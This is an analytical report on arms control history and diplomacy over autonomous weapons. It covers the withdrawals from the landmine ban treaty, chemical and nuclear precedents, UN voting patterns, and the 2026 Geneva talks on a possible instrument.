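In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Its supporters had negotiated it outside the UN's consensus talks. The treaty allows mines designed to destroy vehicles. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million anti-personnel mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

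During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help to defend the South against a much larger army. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. South Korea has not joined either. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States nevertheless used anti-personnel mines only once after that, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. Then in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that lets American commanders use mines anywhere, although the United States had originally sought an exception only for Korea.

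Russia's neighbours joined the mine ban treaty when an invasion seemed unlikely. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004, and Latvia and Ukraine followed in 2005. Finland relied on mines to defend its border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and waited until 2012 to join, after its government had set aside money for replacement weapons. Poland ratified the treaty the same year.

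Lithuania was the first of these states to leave a weapons ban, the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, said no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty before. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

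Twelve days after that exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the five countries left on the dates below. The mine-clearance charity MAG gives the same dates.

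| State | Gave notice | Left the mine treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited the threat from Russia. The four ministers said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to a statement quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Lithuania's foreign minister called Russia the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe and said Lithuania needed every available means of defence, according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*.

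The treaty's exit rule gave them another reason to hurry. If a state is at war when its six months' notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The rule is meant to keep members from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also means a state expecting a war has to leave before the fighting starts. ICDS concludes that the five left while they could still do so lawfully.

Ukraine had missed that chance. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its present circumstances when it joined. ICDS finds this argument hard to accept, because the treaty exists to restrain armies in war. According to Abramson, the other members rejected the suspension in December 2025, so they still consider Ukraine bound. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Ukraine has used the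 mines anyway. It also reports that 162 countries belonged to the treaty in November 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Galka Reczko (2026), in *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots*, writes that Poland and Finland plan to produce millions of mines.

All five states that left the treaty have a land border with Russia or Belarus. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), and only eight of them had such a border. Of the other three, Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations, Norway has neither left nor tried to suspend, and Belarus, which is Russia's ally, has stayed in. This is strong evidence that a severe threat can make states abandon a ban they accepted in safer times. A state's dependence on a weapon can therefore change, and a treaty that has lasted through years of peace may not yet have faced a real test.

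The mine treaty offered these states little reason to stay. It provides for help with clearing mines and treating victims, which is of limited use to a country preparing to defend itself against an invasion. All five had a security guarantee from NATO when they left. Finland had joined the treaty while it was outside the alliance, and left the treaty after gaining 31 allies. Protection from allies may reduce a state's need for a weapon, but it did not remove that need here.

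The allies left together in response to Russia, which had never joined, so their withdrawals do not fit the earlier model, in which each state that arms gives its rival a reason to do the same. Leaving together was probably easier, because they shared the kind of criticism that Lithuania had faced alone when it left the cluster munitions treaty. No country followed Lithuania out of that treaty, but the other four allies had never belonged to it. Vanuatu became the treaty's 112th member in March 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*. Human Rights Watch (2026) knew of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since states adopted the treaty in 2008.

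The five countries that left the mine treaty were rejecting a ban that bound only their side, since Russia was free to use mines throughout. Their withdrawal is therefore also poor evidence of deadlock. They might have accepted a ban that Russia also obeyed, but nobody has been able to offer one. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put them in the same position.

### Chemical weapons

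Chemical weapons appealed to states that could not build nuclear ones. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, described chemical and biological weapons as a poor man's atomic bomb and said that Iran should at least consider them for its defence. Iran knew their effects from its war with Iraq between 1980 and 1988. Iraq, which had about a third of Iran's population, used mustard gas and nerve agents against massed Iranian infantry to make up for having fewer soldiers. This broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using such weapons in war and which Iraq had joined in 1931, but other governments did little to punish Iraq.

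The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the protocol by banning possession as well as use and giving inspectors access to factories. Several Arab governments had argued that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria stayed out at first, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

At least officially, the Arab governments were willing to give up their chemical weapons if Israel gave up a more powerful kind of weapon, but a treaty on chemical weapons alone could not offer them that exchange. A frontline state could similarly refuse to renounce autonomous weapons while its neighbour kept a much larger army or more missiles. It might reject a ban on autonomous weapons alone even if it preferred a wider agreement to an arms race.

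Most holdouts from the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually joined, but few did so because the treaty had become more attractive. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a deal to end its isolation, and Iraq in 2009 under a new government. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. International investigators later found the Syrian government responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. By 2018 the treaty had 193 members, none had left, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside.

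The Chemical Weapons Convention gave weaker states more in return than the mine treaty did. Members promise to help any member that faces a chemical attack, and they may not sell certain industrial chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The great powers also had to accept the same rules as everyone else. Russia and the United States owned most of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in 2023.

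South Korea joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and had destroyed its declared stockpile by 2008, even though North Korea stayed outside the treaty and probably kept thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. South Korea has never publicly acknowledged having had such weapons. They probably added little to its security, because its conventional forces were strong, its troops had protective equipment and the United States had promised to defend it. It still refuses to join the mine treaty. How much a state needs a particular weapon therefore seems to matter more than whether it faces a dangerous neighbour.

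Gas had some use for other armies too. CNAS notes that the threat of gas alone forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and makes them shoot less accurately. CNAS thinks most states gave gas up because this advantage did not outweigh the suffering it caused and the risk of retaliation in kind. The risk of retaliation might also restrain the use of autonomous weapons, but only if each side could tell that the other had used them. The use of gas is easier to detect because it leaves distinctive injuries and chemical traces.

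Autonomous weapons also differ from gas in their appeal to great powers, which had other ways to do most of what gas could do. If China, Russia and the United States expect autonomous weapons to do things that other weapons cannot, they will be much less willing to destroy their stocks first. Weaker states would then lack one of the main inducements that the chemical treaty gave them.

### Nuclear weapons

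The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave its members openly unequal rights. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and could keep them, although France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but the nuclear powers have kept their weapons. CNAS attributes this to military value, arguing that nuclear weapons cause much more suffering than gas but are also uniquely effective.

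India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later, and India objected to a treaty that let China keep its bomb. India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974. Pakistan lost more than half its population in 1971, when Bangladesh became independent after a war in which India intervened. It began a weapons programme soon afterwards and tested in 1998. Israel, whose neighbours far outnumbered it, had probably built its first weapons by 1967, though it has never confirmed this. All three believed they had a strong security need, which the treaty's offer of civilian technology did not meet.

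China, India and Pakistan are the closest historical match to the chain of rivals in the earlier model. Pakistan also said for years that it would join the treaty if India did, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma more than a deadlock. But Pakistan risked nothing by making this offer while India was certain to refuse. It may have preferred both countries to have nuclear weapons, because its army was smaller than India's and the weapons would help to protect it even if India had them too.

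Elsewhere, nuclear weapons spread less than President Kennedy had feared. In 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine are known or believed to have them now. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued secret weapons programmes in the 1970s, despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States pressed them to stop, and had leverage because both depended on it for their defence. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, but South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty.

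Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return it received reactor fuel, financial help and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and Britain and the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine. Any frontline government, Ukraine especially, now has good reason to doubt a written assurance offered in exchange for giving up a weapon.

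States can sometimes get a treaty's benefits without joining it. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use, even though India had kept its weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This may have been sensible diplomacy, but it gave India part of what other states had received for renouncing the bomb. If a treaty on autonomous weapons offered its members access to civilian AI, a similar exception for one important holdout would make membership less valuable to the rest.

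The nuclear treaty is a poor model for autonomous weapons in most other respects. It let strong states keep a weapon that weak states gave up, whereas a treaty that considered who needs autonomous weapons might have to do the reverse. It also relies on inspections, and uranium and plutonium are much easier to inspect than software.

### How much can a few cases prove?

These cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they aren't a representative sample. A state that quietly gives up a useful weapon attracts less attention than one that leaves a treaty, so histories of arms control probably understate how often dependent states comply. For example, Norway's decision to stay in the mine treaty is less well known than Finland's decision to leave. The sample also leaves out weapons, such as the tank, that nobody seriously tried to ban, perhaps because so many armies wanted them.

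The cases are not independent. CNAS thinks the success of the mine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. Counting the five withdrawals from the mine treaty as separate tests would exaggerate the evidence, because all five countries decided within two months with the same enemy in mind, and four of them followed a joint recommendation.

Historians also often argue in a circle, concluding that a state depended on a weapon because it refused to give it up, and then explaining the refusal by the dependence. A fairer test would measure each state's need before negotiations began, using its borders, its enemies' forces and the alternatives it had, and then check whether that need predicted its decision. The comparison of states that border Russia or Belarus comes closest to this, but those that left the mine ban treaty all feared the same country, and Norway stayed in despite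 its border with Russia.

Great powers also refused several of these bans, which complicates the test further. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty, and the United States also wanted submarines. Of the countries outside the treaty before the withdrawals, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea all had a hostile neighbour or an unresolved territorial conflict. But several members did too, including Ukraine, which joined nine years before Russia first attacked it.

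## How have these states voted and negotiated on autonomous weapons?

If states short of soldiers and frontline states have the most to gain from autonomous weapons, they should resist rules on these weapons more than great powers do. UN General Assembly votes since 2023 and the 2026 Geneva negotiations can be used to test this. Russia and the United States did most of the blocking in Geneva. Frontline states were widely reluctant only in 2024, when several abstained in the General Assembly.

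### Votes at the General Assembly

Austria put forward resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, none of which restricted any weapon. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to set up informal talks in New York open to every UN member. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the parties to the CCW to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

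The table shows how the states of most interest voted. A dash means that a state neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Most such states voted in favour, but nine did not vote in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and more did not vote in the other two years. Taiwan has no vote because it is not a UN member.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
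|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | – | Abstained | – |
| Poland | – | Abstained | Abstained |
| Finland, Norway | – | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| United States | – | – | Against |
| Russia, Belarus | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
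| India | Against | Abstained | – |

The other votes against and abstentions came from states with no obvious link to the claim. In 2023, Mali voted against, and Madagascar, Niger, South Sudan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2024, Fiji, Nicaragua and Syria abstained, according to a second Human Rights Watch statement (2024). In 2025, Burundi voted against, and Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The dash for Ukraine in 2025 almost certainly means a yes vote, because Ukraine took part in two votes on outer space at the same meeting.

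Seven countries from Norway to Ukraine border Russia or Belarus and fear Russia. Five of them abstained in 2024, when only about one in ten of all voting states abstained or opposed. This is the best evidence in the voting record for the claim that frontline states resist rules, but none of the seven opposed or abstained in 2023, and only Poland did in 2025. China and Russia opposed or abstained every year, and the United States joined them in 2025.

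Military need does not easily explain why frontline states abstained in some years but not others. Russia was attacking Ukraine throughout the three years, and Ukraine remained short of soldiers. If need had decided the votes, the states that abstained in 2024 should have abstained again in 2025.

The content of the resolutions fits the voting pattern better. The 2024 resolution created a second forum in New York, where no state would have had the veto it has in the CCW. The 2025 resolution supported the CCW's work and did not provide for more talks in New York, an omission Stop Killer Robots complains about in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Most of the frontline states that abstained in 2024 did not abstain in 2025. India, which has long argued that the CCW is the right forum, went from opposing to abstaining, and in 2025 did neither.

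A state could prefer to negotiate in the CCW because it wants to keep the weapons and values having a veto. But a state that would accept limits only if Russia did too would also prefer the CCW, where nothing passes without Russia's consent. At the UN General Assembly in New York, a majority might move towards a treaty that Russia would ignore.

Poland is the exception because it abstained even after the resolution no longer included the New York talks. It did not oppose or abstain on a broader resolution about military AI at the same meeting, so its reservation seems to be specifically about autonomous weapons. Of the frontline states near Russia, Poland fits the claim best.

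The American and Israeli votes also changed without an obvious change in military need. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The Trump administration took office between the two votes, and American recruiting was improving. At the December 2025 meeting, the United States and Israel also cast the only two votes against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. Their opposition to the resolution on autonomous weapons was part of a wider pattern, so it is weaker evidence of how much they want the weapons.

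In autumn 2026 a new resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. All UN members vote on disarmament resolutions in this committee before they go to the full Assembly. Earlier resolutions won 164 votes there in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, so support has hardly changed. These totals also depend on attendance. The 2023 resolution lost 12 yes votes between the committee and the full Assembly, while noes and abstentions together rose by only two. The 2026 total therefore shows broad support, but not whether Poland or Israel had changed its position.

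### Other states that face a stronger power

Several states with dangerous neighbours have supported rules. Armenia, Moldova and the Philippines were among the 30 countries that co-sponsored Austria's 2025 resolution. Russia keeps troops in a breakaway region of Moldova, and Chinese ships regularly confront Philippine ones in the South China Sea. Armenia lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020, partly because Azerbaijan had better drones, including Israeli munitions that circle above a battlefield before striking.

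Under the share rule, when both sides acquire autonomous weapons, the weaker one gains only if it compares better with its enemy in machines than in soldiers. Azerbaijan has far more oil and gas money to spend on machines, so Armenia has good reason to want limits. Pakistan is the weaker side in its dangerous rivalry with India, yet it has called for a ban since 2013, perhaps for the same reason.

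These four countries show that fear of a stronger power doesn't by itself make a government oppose rules. However, sponsoring a resolution that restricts nothing is much easier than giving up a weapon, and none of the four is known for producing advanced autonomous weapons. Poland has a growing arms industry that makes loitering munitions. A state's ability to build the weapons may therefore affect its vote more than fear of an enemy does. Similarly, industry seemed to predict adoption better than a shortage of soldiers did.

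### The expert group in 2026

The CCW's group of government experts finished its work in early September 2026. Since 2024 its Dutch chair had been revising a draft of the elements that an instrument might contain. By 4 September, 76 states had said the draft could serve as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, so a small majority of its 128 members were ready to negotiate.

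They had supported versions from before the last round of changes. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) describes a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the draft intensively during the final 15 hours and removed wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

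The United States and Russia could each block consensus, so the states that had supported the earlier draft had to accept a weaker one or end up with no agreed text. Consensus on the final text therefore doesn't mean that 128 states wanted the same thing.

How often each country spoke is a rough sign of who was trying to shape the draft. In the March session, Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. South Korea, Israel, India, Japan and Turkey were among those that spoke at least five times, while Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states each spoke fewer than five times. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more.

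Austria and Brazil spoke often and want a treaty, so frequent speaking does not necessarily signal obstruction. The figures suggest that South Korea cared a good deal about the wording, while most of Russia's neighbours left the debate to others. Those neighbours would probably have said more if they had expected the draft to take away weapons they badly needed.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

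The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They were due to finish on Friday 20 November but agreed on an outcome only early on Saturday. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new rulebook, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold reports that the proposal was for a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted one within a year.

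None of the seven countries faces an obvious threat of invasion, so they would probably give up little by renouncing autonomous weapons. This fits the first half of the claim, that states differ in how much they gain. But by the middle of the week, support had spread well beyond such safe countries. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts supporters equal to about three-quarters of the convention's membership, though the count might include states that attended as observers. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story, also reported that about 100 states supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

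Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and repeatedly objected to the wording on the last day. The pro-treaty states kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold's account shows how the central commitment shrank.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
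| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday the draft no longer required the result to be binding, but Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Some diplomats suspected this was a bargaining tactic. Either way, it is hard to persuade a delegate who cannot agree to negotiations by offering concessions on what they would cover.

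The United States also opposed binding rules, and its delegates joined Russia's in weakening the text. But the accounts give Russia the leading part in the final hours, and they don't establish whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had. Israel is on record as opposing binding rules, but its part in the drafting is less clear. The decisive sessions were closed, and Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But news agencies agree on the main point, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to American, Russian and Israeli opposition.

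Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The optimistic case is that the parties have now agreed to work on the instrument itself and to aim for 2028, whereas the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

This is a small advance at best. States have not agreed on what the instrument should contain or whether it will be legally binding, and a single party can still block its adoption. Campaigners responded by calling for a treaty process outside the CCW.

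### What South Korea and Ukraine seem to want

In 2023 South Korea joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, Britain and the United States in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the CCW experts. The draft would have prohibited weapons that could not comply with the existing laws of war and required armies to take precautions with the rest, such as limiting where and for how long a weapon could operate. Armies could still have used autonomous weapons that complied with those laws, including against people.

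South Korea also joins the Netherlands in sponsoring the General Assembly's broader resolutions on military AI. The 2025 resolution, which invited states to exchange views in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5. South Korea therefore wants to take part in making rules, and seems to prefer general principles and existing law to a new ban.

Ukraine's diplomatic position is harder to establish. It abstained in 2024, almost certainly voted yes in 2025 and spoke fewer than five times at the March 2026 session. Its defence ministry's rule on verifying targets would be compatible with many of the proposals for human control, but does not commit Ukraine to joining a treaty.

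According to a secondhand account of Guardian reporting, Ukraine is among the states open to a new protocol, while South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany are among those resisting binding law. The draft articles South Korea supported are consistent with this account. So is Ukraine's 2025 vote, although it concerned finishing a draft rather than accepting a protocol. The account is too indirect to settle either country's position.

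If the account is right, the two countries' positions don't fit the claim well. If the claim were true, Ukraine should be the most resistant of all, because it is short of soldiers, at war and outnumbered. South Korea's resistance is weak support for the claim, even though its supply of young men is shrinking so fast, because Britain, France and Germany reportedly took the same position without facing a comparable threat on their borders. All four countries have a large arms industry and a close military relationship with the United States.

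### Why didn't frontline states resist more?

The simplest explanation is that most frontline states don't mind the rules under discussion. Ukraine's successes have come mainly from remote control and terminal guidance, and the experts' description of an autonomous weapon covers neither, because a person has chosen the target. A government that expects to keep nearly everything it uses has little reason to fight over the wording. If so, Ukraine would object strongly to a draft that required an operator to stay in contact with a drone until impact. No such requirement stayed in the drafts long enough to test this.

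Frontline states may also be supporting a treaty in public because they expect Russia and the United States to block it. Suppose that a state gains 1 point of goodwill by supporting a treaty but would lose 4 points if the treaty took effect. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else will block the treaty, the state gains 1 point from supporting it and loses 0.4 points on average. Supporting the treaty benefits the state as long as that chance is below 25%. With three determined opponents at the talks, it was close to zero. Support from a frontline state is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the treaty.

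This explanation is hard to disprove because it treats both support and silence as hidden opposition. The 2024 abstentions count somewhat against it. Governments that cared only about goodwill would have voted yes, since abstaining exposed them to criticism and could not stop a resolution that had 166 votes. Ukraine and the others that abstained were evidently willing to show their reservations in public at least once.

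Frontline states have mostly not followed the United States in these votes, although many of them depend on it for protection. In 2024, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states abstained when the United States did not. When the United States moved to opposition in 2025, all of them except Poland moved in the opposite direction. They might have been coordinating with one another or with other Europeans, as the Baltic states and Poland did when they left the mine treaty. Israel is the only frontline state whose vote moved in the same direction as America's.

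These states may also have a more principled motive. As with landmines, a frontline state could sincerely want a ban that bound both sides and still refuse to disarm alone. Because Russia is opposed, nobody has offered Ukraine or the Baltic states such a ban.

The vetoes are evidence mainly against the second half of the claim, that universal restraint is unachievable because the gains are unequal. Russia and the United States would have blocked binding rules even if every frontline state and every state short of soldiers had strongly supported them, so paying Ukraine or South Korea to support a protocol in November would not have changed the outcome. Likewise, in the submarine talks of 1921–22, American opposition would have defeated a ban even if France had accepted it.

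The first half of the claim could still be true. Ukraine may gain more from autonomous weapons than the United States does and still be less able to refuse a treaty, because it depends on foreign money and arms. A great power can obstruct a popular proposal with fewer consequences. How hard a state fights in a negotiation depends on its power as well as its interests, so the most visible opponents of a treaty may not be the states that would lose most from it.

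Russia has opposed rules on autonomous weapons more consistently than Ukraine has, though it has more than three times Ukraine's population. If a shortage of soldiers were the main cause of opposition, Ukraine should have been the more consistent opponent. But Russia has to pay large bonuses to attract soldiers, so a defender of that explanation could describe it as short of recruits too.

### What votes reveal about payoffs

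A vote on landmines is the best reason for caution. At the same meeting in December 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution urging every state to join the mine ban treaty and comply with it. Only Russia voted against it, even though five countries were then leaving the treaty and Ukraine was trying to suspend it.

So a state's failure to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons is weak evidence that it would give them up. In the committee that year, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and South Korea each explained their positions on mines, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). None gave an individual explanation on autonomous weapons, although some may have joined a group statement that Britain delivered. They may have seen a more immediate need to defend their use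 of mines.

Voting no doesn't prove that a state wants the weapon either. In December 2025 Britain, France and the United States opposed a resolution demanding human control over the command of nuclear weapons, although all three had publicly committed themselves to such control in 2022. They evidently objected to something other than the principle, perhaps to the General Assembly making demands about their nuclear forces. The United States could oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons because it dislikes international regulation, even if its generals intend to keep people in charge.

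Votes on single paragraphs are more informative than votes on whole resolutions because they isolate what a state dislikes. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in favour, but the paragraph that mentioned future negotiations received only 138, with 5 against and 14 abstentions. Some of the difference arose because 20 fewer states voted on the paragraph. But abstentions also doubled, so several governments that accepted the resolution had doubts about negotiating.

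Even a roll call on that paragraph could not show whether a government would reject a treaty under any conditions or fears Russian cheating, because either kind of government might abstain. To tell them apart, diplomats would have to ask each government what it would do if its rival joined and inspectors could verify compliance. Russia has so far refused to negotiate, so no other government has had to answer.

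## Which coalitions could still hold, and on what terms?

The November talks in Geneva left the governments that want binding rules with two more years of negotiating by consensus. But states can also agree on limits in smaller groups, and some of these agreements would not need Russian or American consent.

Possible coalitions can be compared on three tests: whether the members would be better off even if everyone else armed, whether any member would gain by leaving, and how much the agreement would reduce the use of autonomous weapons. The third test matters because an agreement that requires almost nothing of its members can pass the first two. Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, for example, could promise never to field autonomous weapons, but that would not reduce their use in any war.

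### A treaty made outside the CCW

Campaigners against landmines were in a similar position in May 1996, when the parties to the CCW agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, which became the mine treaty. Governments can also get around a veto through the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

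Minor (2025), in *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, predicted that the CCW would never agree to negotiate and that states wanting rules would need another route. She argues that a treaty would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out. A treaty has wide nominal support, with 130 countries in favour by Løvold's count in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Negotiators could start from the experts' September text, which Human Rights Watch judged good enough for that purpose in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Outside the CCW, a majority could restore the wording that American and Russian diplomats removed.

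What the members would gain is less clear. In the ten-state model, five low-gain states did better by holding back together, but only because each would otherwise have threatened the others. Ireland and New Zealand don't threaten each other, so a treaty among safe countries like these would have to benefit them indirectly, by making the weapons less respectable or by stopping their own companies from exporting them.

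The treaty would therefore need members that make weapons. Creutz lists France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the main supporters of a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that in November France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Neither seems ready to lead a breakaway. Austria and Brazil would be more natural hosts, but they were among the states that softened their positions in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

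Safe members would have little reason to leave such a treaty, but frontline members might, as five frontline states left the mine treaty. The main objection is that the treaty would bind states that hardly use autonomous weapons and leave out those that do. Its defenders can reply that the United States almost stopped using anti-personnel mines for nearly three decades without joining the ban. But the American military had other weapons that could replace mines, whereas it evidently expects to rely on autonomy, having set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

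### Narrower rules that soldier-short states could accept

A treaty could also demand less. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC has proposed similar prohibitions since 2021. It would let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but would limit where, for how long and on what scale they operate. Minor found that the Geneva experts had debated such limits at length but had not discussed in detail weapons that target people.

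The two kinds of rule would have different effects.

| Autonomous weapon | Ban on attacking people | Limits of place and time |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for radars | Legal | Legal within a set area and period |
| Gun that shoots down drones | Legal | Legal around a fixed site |
| Uncrewed boat hunting landing ships | Legal, though the ships carry soldiers | Legal in a declared zone |
| Border gun that fires at infiltrators | Illegal | Legal in a fenced strip |
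| Quadcopters like those in the Chasiv Yar trial | Illegal if they attack soldiers on foot | Legal if the area is small and has no civilians |

A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would do little to restrict Taiwan, because the targets it most needs to hit are ships, landing craft and aircraft. Israel could keep automatic defences against Hezbollah's drones. South Korea's plan for its border posts does not involve machines that fire at anyone. Ukraine would give up the most, because guns that fired automatically at infiltrating infantry would suit its thinly held front. But it could still use remotely controlled guns, which would also be less likely to shoot its own soldiers.

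Narrower rules can work with fewer members. In the ten-state model, universal restraint became possible for a class of weapons that did half the harm but supplied only 4 of a high-gain state's 12 points. If weapons that attack people are such a class, and supply 1 of a low-gain state's 3 points, a low-gain state that renounces them loses that point but is spared half a point of harm by each other member. Four low-gain states would be enough to make the ban worthwhile for them, compared with five for a complete ban. If all ten states joined, each low-gain state would be 3.5 points better off and each high-gain state half a point better off, so nobody would need a side payment. The ban would still need enforcement, because a high-gain state could get 4 points by leaving. And if Ukraine wanted autonomy mainly to attack infantry, it would lose more from the ban than this example assumes.

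The obvious objection is that autonomous weapons that attack vehicles would still kill the people inside them. Both armies in Ukraine also carry soldiers in civilian pickups and vans, so software allowed to attack any "vehicle" would endanger everyone on the road. The ICRC's wording avoids this by allowing only targets that are military by nature, but it would also make the weapons much less useful against supply lines. Compliance would be hard to check, because a software change could turn a drone that attacks tanks into one that attacks people.

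Limits of place and time are easier to accept because armies can interpret them more loosely. An army could declare the whole front a permitted area and call a six-month campaign one operation. Armies would put up more resistance to a numerical limit, such as an area of 5 square kilometres for no more than an hour, because it would restrict them more.

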